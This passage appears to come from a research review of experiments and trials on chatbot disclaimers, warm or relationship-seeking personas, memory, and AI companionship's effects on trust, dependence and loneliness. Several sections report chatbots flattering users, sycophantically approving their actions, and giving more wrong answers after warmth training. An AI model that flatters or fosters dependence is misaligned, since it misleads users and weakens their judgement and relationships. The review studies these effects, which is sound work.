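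*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to the case of a user who knows the speaker is an AI. In its American sample, people liked chatbots less and had less cognitive trust in them (trust in their competence) when the replies included disclaimers or statements that the speaker was an AI. The paper did not report a similar drop in affective (emotional) trust. The replies also differed in their other wording, which may partly explain these results. People may also find the phrase "as an AI" irritating, and so like a chatbot less without changing what they believe about it.

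Some users would learn something from a notice that the speaker is an AI, including people who meet a website chatbot with a human name and people who have come to believe that their AI companion is a person or has feelings. The experiments recruited mostly from the general public, so they are a poor guide to how someone with a strong attachment would react.

### "Not therapy" and professional titles

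None of these experiments compared a chatbot labeled "not therapy" or "not medical advice" with the same chatbot without those words, and none tested calling a chatbot a therapist, doctor, coach or tutor. The closest role labels were "AI nurse" and "trained professional travel assistant", and neither experiment measured whether people acted on what they read.

Landrum and colleagues came closest to testing a scope disclaimer when they described ChatGPT as a general-purpose AI that was "not purpose-built for clinical use". Participants still found its advice as credible as the AI nurse's. Such a statement may therefore do little to reduce a chatbot's credibility, just as the dietary supplement disclaimer did little to change how people saw the product. But participants also had their own opinions of ChatGPT, and no group read about it without the phrase, so the study can't isolate the phrase's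 effect. *CompanionSim* suggests that disclaimers inside a reply can lower trust in a chatbot's competence, but it grouped them with statements that the speaker was an AI.

A scope disclaimer is also meant to send people to another kind of help, and ratings of credibility or empathy do not measure whether it does. The student could fully accept that talking to Maya is not therapy and still find it comforting. The disclaimer would then give them no reason to stop or to call a counsellor. To test whether it works, researchers would have to record whether people in distress contact someone else, and whether they tell the chatbot less in the meantime.

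The role label above a disclaimer may matter too. If an app called its chatbot a "caring companion" and added "not therapy" underneath, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the label to influence users more than the disclaimer, because participants were much more likely to believe that their chatbot cared than to believe a warning about it. But each participant read only one description, and "not therapy" is much milder than the warning in the experiment.

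## Short experiments on tone, persona and memory

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied both the notice or role label and the chatbot's replies. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each participant sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant always replied with false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. In one reply, it claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

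The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four screens. The first had nothing extra, the second had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and the third had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. On the fourth, people had to click that button before continuing.

People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who only saw the icon. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked it.

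The optional button probably looks more effective than it was, because people who chose to click may already have been suspicious. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone clicked it. Both buttons led to information about the particular reply, while the icon would have been the same beside any reply. All the replies were false, so the experiment can't show whether checking helps people keep trusting true ones.

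Liao and Sundar attribute the effect of style to a weaker sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In an earlier conference abstract, they attributed it to a stronger sense of social presence, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

### Warmth and checking

*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of a warm tone when a chatbot gave both right and wrong answers. The 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, click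 a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = .030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimated rise for right answers was almost the same, from 50% to 66%, but was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people follow the chatbot more in general, without making them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

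Warmth did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even on the questions that the chatbot got wrong (p = .347). This is compatible with the rise in agreement because each question had four options, so someone who would otherwise have picked a different wrong option could switch to the chatbot's wrong answer without becoming less accurate. The paper describes warmth as influencing reliance indirectly, through this rise in agreement.

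Whether people checked the answers depended mostly on the person, and warmth had no measurable effect. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites (p < .001). The researchers treat this trust as an existing attitude, but they asked about it after the task, when the chatbot's tone and mistakes could already have changed it.

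Checking ordinary websites did not measurably improve people's accuracy (p = .663), but consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy (p = .008). The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A quick search could easily seem to confirm those answers, which may explain why checking websites did not measurably help. In these cases, a search button is less useful than a button that checks the evidence for a particular claim.

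### Politeness

A polite style may make people more careful. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024), Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a difficult 30-question quiz. Some students had help from a neutral chatbot, some from a polite one that used phrases such as "with respect", and some had no AI help. The chatbot was wrong on nine of the questions.

Pak and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection, a method that separates the ability to spot errors from a general reluctance to accept answers. The usual measure of that ability is:

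sensitivity = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here, z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who rejects 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a sensitivity of 0.84. Someone who rejects 64% and 31% is more sceptical of both but about as good at telling them apart, with a sensitivity of 0.85. Students who used the polite chatbot had modestly higher sensitivity than those who used the neutral one, and were also more reluctant to accept the chatbot's answers.

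Pak and colleagues had predicted this result, partly because earlier research suggested that an impolite or formal machine can lower people's confidence in their own ability and make them depend on it more. The way they produced the polite answers suggests another explanation. They asked a chatbot to add politeness markers to the neutral answers. The polite version of the false answer they print as an example ends by suggesting that the claim "warrants polite further inquiry". This expresses doubt more than courtesy, and the neutral version has nothing like it.

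The instructions for that example also specified a less conversational, more encyclopedic style, so the result doesn't contradict Liao and Sundar's finding that a more conversational style makes false information more credible. Students also learned after every question whether they had answered correctly, so they could discover how often the chatbot was wrong.

### Warmth can change the answers themselves

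In the experiments on warmth and politeness, researchers tried to change the style of the answers without changing their content. Developers who make a chatbot warmer may change both. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warmer models on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

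Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated an incorrect belief. Training on replies rewritten in a cold style did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so warmth is a more likely cause than the training process itself. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects.

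Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested models without users, but the extra errors they found in warm models could compound the effect of warmth on people. If a neutral chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its users accept half of its wrong answers, they accept 5 wrong answers in every 100 answers. If warmth raised the error rate to 17% and the acceptance rate to 67%, they would accept about 11 (0.17 × 0.67). These figures combine results from different models and questions, so they only illustrate how the two effects could multiply.

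### Flattery and warnings about it

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by a chatbot. It is particularly hard to detect in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

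People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, and they note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

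In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to test warnings. All 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

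The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations. Only the reductions in moral trust (the belief that the chatbot has integrity) and in willingness to use it again were significant.

| | Non-human notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Willingness to use it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
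| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warning banners also made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but people felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel this way.

Their conclusion that the labels did not reduce the chatbot's influence is slightly too strong. They had decided in advance to treat a label as having no meaningful effect only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit is still possible.

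A benefit of that size would leave most of flattery's effect on this belief in place. Judging by the published confidence interval, the 1.03-point difference in the earlier experiment is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so a 0.20 improvement from a warning would remove about a third of it. The results for willingness to repair the conflict are less clear, because flattery reduced it by only about 0.26 standard deviations and the interval for the second banner allows an improvement of up to 0.17.

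The banner's wording may be part of the problem. The chatbot was supposed to approve of whatever people had done, so its approval was no evidence that they were right. But the banner said only that it "may" agree with people who were wrong, so a user could believe the warning, reason correctly from it, and still become more convinced that they were right. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that they were right, and takes the banner to mean that the chatbot approves of everyone who is right and 60% of people who are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot's approval should raise their estimate to 62.5% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6)).

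*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a flattering chatbot can make users more likely to spiral into a false belief, even if they reason perfectly and know exactly how the chatbot behaves. Real users may not want to discount flattery. The paper cites research in which some people became sceptical when they noticed it, while others considered it valid or even desirable.

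### Persona and first-person speech

Persona is hard to separate from tone because a chatbot conveys much of its character through how it replies. In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine being in a conflict and read a single AI reply about it. The reply either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a machine-like or a human-like style. For the human-like style, GPT-4o rewrote the replies in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

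Replies that approved of people's behaviour raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points, while a friendly, human-like style had no significant effect on this belief or on willingness to repair the conflict. But one reply about an imaginary conflict is a weak test of persona. A companion app's character might gain influence as a user gets to know it, and its personality might make the user return more often.

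*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,165 Americans, who saw a simulated language model as more human-like when they could hear its replies as well as read them. However, seeing a program as human-like is not the same as relying on it.

Calling itself "I" is one of the simplest ways for a chatbot to describe itself as a person would. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, only doubt expressed in the first person made people less willing to use the system again. Argot and fellow students at Aalborg University had 24 people answer trivia questions with a chatbot that sounded certain or uncertain and, independently, called itself "I" or "the system". People rated the chatbot as more competent when it sounded certain. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the pronoun, or a difference in how people responded to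 doubt from "I" and from "the system".

### Memory

Short experiments provide very little evidence on memory, because participants in a single session usually have no earlier conversations for the chatbot to remember. None of the experiments described so far gave a chatbot memory of past conversations, so they can't show whether remembered details make people trust it more, confide in it more or agree with it more often.

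The closest evidence on users is the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which people accepted faulty suggestions more often after answering a chatbot's questions about their preferences. A chatbot that had stored someone's preferences from earlier conversations might have a similar effect, since its suggestions would also seem to take the person's needs into account. But people in the experiment may have accepted the suggestions partly because answering questions made them feel they had done their share of the work, and stored memory requires no such effort at the time.

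Indirect evidence also suggests that stored context could make models more agreeable. Chatbots can use memory by adding stored details to the text the model reads before it replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher added similar details to their test questions, such as a user's incorrect belief or a statement that the user was sad. Incorrect beliefs raised the error rates of both the original and the warm models. A stored note about what a user believes could have the same effect, but these tests put the details in the current message, and an old note might influence a model less.

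A good experiment would have to separate the effect of using a remembered detail from the effect of mentioning it. Maya's explanation may improve if she remembers that the student struggles with probability, and the student would then be right to rely on it more. But if she only adds "I remember you were worried about this", the student may trust the explanation more even though it is no better. Researchers could compare an answer improved by the stored detail, a standard answer that only mentions the detail, and the same standard answer without the mention. They would also need to make some of the answers wrong, to see whether the student became less likely to notice mistakes.

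### Comparing notices with the rest of the conversation

Comparing a stated limit directly with tone, persona or memory requires randomising both in the same experiment, as Liao and Sundar did with the warning icon and conversational style. Their results favour style, which changed how credible people found the false information, while the icon alone did not lower their trust. But a significant result for style and not for the icon doesn't prove that style has a larger effect. With about 60 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the icon.

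Cheng and colleagues also directly compared the effects of flattery with those of labelling the source as an AI or a person. They showed 801 people a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour in an imaginary conflict. Approval raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.04 points. The label had no significant effect on either measure and did not measurably change the effect of approval. But it did affect moral trust in the adviser, which people rated 1.09 points higher when they thought the adviser was human.

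This is good evidence that flattery influences people more than knowing that the adviser is an AI. But like most of the earlier experiments on labels, this experiment did not test reminding people who already know they are talking to an AI. People who saw the adviser as more objective were also more influenced by its flattery. A notice that made a chatbot seem much less objective might therefore help, although the flattery warnings in the later experiment reduced perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations.

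The student experiment at Aalborg also varied two features together, but it expressed doubt about particular answers rather than in a general notice. None of these three experiments combined a scope disclaimer with a warm persona, or any stated limit with memory. In the large experiment on flattery warnings, every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, and only the banner varied.

Results from separate experiments cannot simply be ranked, partly because the size of an effect depends on which versions researchers compare. In *The Decision to Verify*, people rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A colder chatbot might have produced a larger difference in agreement. Flattery would probably have had a smaller effect if Cheng and colleagues had compared it with a balanced reply instead of disapproval. Notices also vary, from a small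 icon to a banner that describes a specific fault.

The experiments measured different outcomes too. Liao and Sundar asked how credible false information seemed, *The Decision to Verify* recorded which answers people chose, and Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own behaviour. Researchers can convert all of these results into standard deviations, but a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in trust is not equivalent to the same drop in the number of wrong answers people accept.

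Separate experiments on notices and tone also cannot show how their effects combine. The invented figures below show how many people out of 100 follow a wrong answer.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50 | 60 |
| Notice | 40 | 58 |

An experiment that tested the notice only with a neutral chatbot would find that it prevented 10 errors, and one that tested warmth only without the notice would find that it caused 10. Someone who added these effects together would expect 50 people to follow the wrong answer with a warm chatbot and the notice, but 58 would, because the notice prevents only two errors in that case.

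Researchers can detect this pattern only by testing all four combinations of tone and notice. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error for the difference in the notice's effect between the two tones is twice the margin for its average effect. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect would take about four times as many participants.

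## Trials that followed users for weeks

A single-session experiment tests a notice while it is new to people and before they have had time to become attached to the chatbot. Over weeks, users may get used to the notice and make the chatbot part of their routine, so a notice that worked on the first day could fail by the thirtieth. The notice could also become more effective over time, because the chatbot's appeal may fade, and someone who ignored "AI can make mistakes" at first may take it more seriously after catching a few errors.

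In several trials lasting two to five weeks, researchers varied the chatbot's manner, the topic of conversation or whether people used a chatbot at all. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so these trials show how attachment develops in people who already know what they would learn from a notice that the chatbot isn't human.

### A volume control for relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves, while the relationship-avoiding versions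 were cold and formal.

The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each layer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a particular direction.

To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues first had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the numbers in the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Finally, they multiplied the vector by a number, λ, which worked like a volume control:

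steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Each participant talked to a version with λ randomly set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with λ at 0.28.

System prompt instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked the models to be less friendly, the prompted models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered models' scores changed by less than 0.25 points.

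The vector that changed the model's friendliness also changed its sycophancy. Over a slightly wider range of settings, from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised the conversation topic and the chatbot's memory. People discussed either their own emotional and personal concerns or British government policy, and the chatbot either remembered earlier conversations or started afresh each day. Participants had consented to talk to an AI, and the weekly questions called it "the AI". Everyone received weekly links to health information or news coverage, depending on their topic, and a fuller explanation of human–AI relationships at the end. No group went without these, so the trial can't show whether they had any effect.

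### Appeal, attachment and wellbeing

The table shows how much higher people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over the month, except those in the last row, which the researchers measured at the end.

| | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
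| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Using its advice or wanting to consult it more | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. The gap narrowed because they came to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the formal ones more engaging. Single-session studies may therefore overstate how much regular users enjoy warmth.

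Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study more than becoming steadily more attached. Their sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

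Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, a pattern that researchers have also described in addiction. They classed 23.4% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But random fluctuations alone could produce a similar share, since liking and wanting can each rise or fall, and chance could put about a quarter of people in each of the four combinations.

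The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person in 20 showed this pattern with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. But slight rises and falls in ratings over a month are much milder than emotional dependence.

The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. 44% stayed, compared with 28% in a separate study with only one chatbot session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones.

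Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship peaked when λ was about 0.5 and were lower when it was 1, perhaps because people find intense displays of feeling from a program off-putting. Making a chatbot less effusive could therefore make users more attached to it.

After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) for emotional health, which mainly covered wellbeing, anxiety and depression, and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) for social health, which mainly covered loneliness and social contact. People felt better immediately after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

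The topic also affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on using the chatbot's advice or wanting to consult it more, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. This may be partly because personal advice is easier to act on than a debate about government policy. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 points to 9.3, so a privacy notice may matter more in the fourth week than at sign-up.

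Memory mattered less than the short experiments suggested. People noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Memory moved people 3 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, while relationship-seeking moved them 14.5 points. People also thought the relationship-seeking versions were more personalised, even when those versions had no memory. However, a month of short conversations gives a chatbot little to remember, so years of use might give different results.

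The trial also found that people who know a chatbot is an AI can still hold different beliefs about what an AI is. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious or having feelings, than people who had used a relationship-avoiding version. Most still doubted that AI is conscious. A notice that a chatbot is not human does not address such beliefs. Kirk and colleagues did not test a statement that the program has no feelings, which would address them.

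### When people choose how much to use a chatbot

Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109. Participants knew they were using ChatGPT, and there was no comparison group that didn't use it.

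In the first version of their paper (March 2025), Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence compared with open-ended ones. In the revised version (October 2025), they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore not good evidence that voice protects people or that personal conversations make them lonelier.

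The trial also does not prove that these features are harmless. About 327 people used each of the three formats (text and two voices), so a simple comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Scores for emotional dependence also started near the minimum. The expressive voice relied on a system prompt, and Kirk and colleagues' tests suggest that users can weaken such instructions during a conversation.

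Both versions of the paper report that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, and that people who trusted it more were more emotionally dependent on it. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people to trust ChatGPT or to use it for longer. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if talking to it had no effect on their loneliness. The first version's claim about heavy users has the same problem, because the researchers did not assign people to that group either.

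Surveys over longer periods suggest that chatbot use and loneliness could each lead to the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

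*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, but only 439 answered the follow-up about a year later. The paper corrects for dropout statistically, which works only if its model of who drops out is accurate.

A trial can avoid this problem by assigning AI use. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did this in France for *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asking one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. In the first group, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*,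 puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that the first group also spent less time with friends and family, though they found the conversations pleasant.

The French trial is much stronger evidence of harm than a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. But with about 6,200 people in each group, it could detect differences as small as about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. It doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding on wellbeing, because they compared different versions of a chatbot, while the French trial compared having personal conversations with carrying on as usual.

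The harm may also have come partly from the task. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations might prolong rumination. A daily diary could prolong it too, and comparison with a control group that carries on as usual can't rule that out.

### Comparisons with other activities

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted another student, talked to a supportive AI "friend" or, as a control, wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

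Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They told the Replika group that it was a companion chatbot and asked them not to share sensitive or identifying information with it. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who used it reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With 155 people finishing, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect like the one in France.

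People who wanted more company at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater effect on their social lives (0.52), and generally a more positive one. Guingrich and Graziano propose that chatbots affect people's relationships with other humans because people see them as human-like. But they did not randomise how human-like Replika seemed, and scores on a standard social health questionnaire did not show the same relationship. People who saw the word games as more human-like also reported greater effects from playing them (0.33), which suggests some people give higher ratings in general.

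*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks later. Most people who are assigned a companion for a study may have little reason to keep it, and those who download one because they are lonely could respond very differently.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found a large rise in attachment over five weeks. In this exploratory study, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about social and emotional matters, while 60 used technology as they normally would. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, mental health and previous AI use. Agreement with "I feel attached to" the AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the active group, relative to each group's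 starting score. This figure compares changes in score, not the share of users who became attached. For someone who began at 2 on the five-point scale, a 33% rise would give a score of about 2.7.

The instructions may have caused some of this rise. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so people who reported attachment may have been doing what the researchers asked. The active group also rated the AI they had been assigned, while the other group rated AI in general.

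Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants in the active group that researchers could read their conversations and not to share identifying information. Attachment rose despite five weeks of these reminders. But the reminders were about privacy, and because everyone in the active group received them, attachment might have risen more or less without them.

### The missing trial of notices

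No published trial lasting a week or more appears to have randomised whether users saw a stated limit or a reminder of one. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The experiments that did vary notices were too short for people to get used to the notices or attached to the AI.

A long trial would have to look for harm as well as benefit. Researchers argue in MSUToday (2026) that reminders could increase dependency, because people who know that a chatbot isn't human may still share intimate details with it, and sharing can deepen attachment. Reminders might also distress people who value a companion chatbot and are already sad that it isn't human. The researchers warn in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that reminders could drive suicidal thoughts in the most extreme cases. These are predictions from related research. The experiments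 on confiding support part of the argument, since people felt less afraid of judgement with an AI, but people did not clearly disclose more to it.

A trial of reminders that a chatbot is not human could recruit people who already use one for company or emotional support and follow them for at least eight weeks. One group would see the reminder at fixed intervals. Another would see a neutral message of the same length at the same times, such as how long the session had lasted, and a third would see no added message. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the reminder's wording from the effect of being interrupted. Researchers could then test each message with both a relationship-seeking and a more formal version of the chatbot, to see whether the reminder still works when the chatbot's manner encourages attachment.

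Researchers testing a reminder would need to measure emotional dependence and contact with friends and family every week, and distress immediately after a reminder. They should also keep following people who stop using the chatbot, because if the reminder drove the most attached users to a competitor's app, the remaining users would look less dependent even if nobody's dependence had fallen. A trial of an accuracy notice would need different outcomes. Researchers could plant harmless questions with right and wrong answers in the first and last weeks, then compare how often people followed each kind of answer.

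For a comparison of two groups, a standard formula gives the number of people who need to finish:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here, d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose the reminder lowers emotional dependence by 0.20 standard deviations. That is optimistic, since the flattery warnings changed moral trust by only 0.18 in a single session. The table shows how many participants are needed to answer each of three questions, comparing the reminder with the neutral message and allowing for a fifth of participants to drop out.

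| | Difference to detect | Finishers per group | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reminder work in week 8? (two groups) | 0.20 | 392 | 980 |
| Does its effect halve between weeks 1 and 8? (two groups) | 0.10 | 1,568 | 3,920 |
| Is its effect half as large with a relationship-seeking chatbot? (four groups) | 0.10 | 3,136 | 15,680 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores in weeks 1 and 8. The third row needs larger groups because it compares two effects, as in the earlier example of tone and notices. Adjusting for people's dependence at the start would reduce all of these numbers.

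University researchers could easily answer the first question. Kirk and colleagues tested three features at once on the same participants, and could have added a notice as a fourth without recruiting anyone else. With about 910 people finishing the study in each half of the sample, they would have had a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations. Answering the third question would take a trial somewhat larger than the French one.

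Severe dependence is much harder to study in the general population. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a notice halved this rate, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group to detect the effect. Developers could run a trial of that size on their own users. Outside researchers would probably have to recruit people who already scored high on dependence and monitor them closely enough to stop showing the notice if it did harm.

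## What logs, posts and interviews show about deployed chatbots

There has been no long trial of notices, so the closest evidence comes from people who use chatbots in their daily lives. ChatGPT shows an accuracy notice below the chat, and Character.AI tells users that its characters are not real people. Researchers have studied users of both products through conversation logs, forum posts and surveys. Some of these records cover months of voluntary use and include people far more attached to a chatbot than most trial participants are.

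None of these observational studies has a comparison group that used the same product without its notice, so they can show that a notice does not prevent all reliance, but not whether it reduces reliance. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users became dependent on a chatbot that displays a notice. The notice halved the number of dependent users if 80 would have become dependent without it, made no difference if 40 would have, and increased the number if 30 would have. The studies can measure only how many users became dependent with the notice, which is not enough to tell these cases apart.

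### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement. To protect privacy, they used a language model, rather than human readers, to check each conversation for signs such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of these users with heavy users, who had each been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

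Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional engagement. Each sign appeared regularly among the tenth of users who showed it most, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI describes emotional engagement with ChatGPT as rare, but ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a pattern affecting one user in 1,000 would involve more than 400,000 people. A notice could help or harm this group without visibly changing the average for all users.

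Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Most showed the signs about as often as before or less often, while a small group showed them increasingly often. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these users' lives caused the increase.

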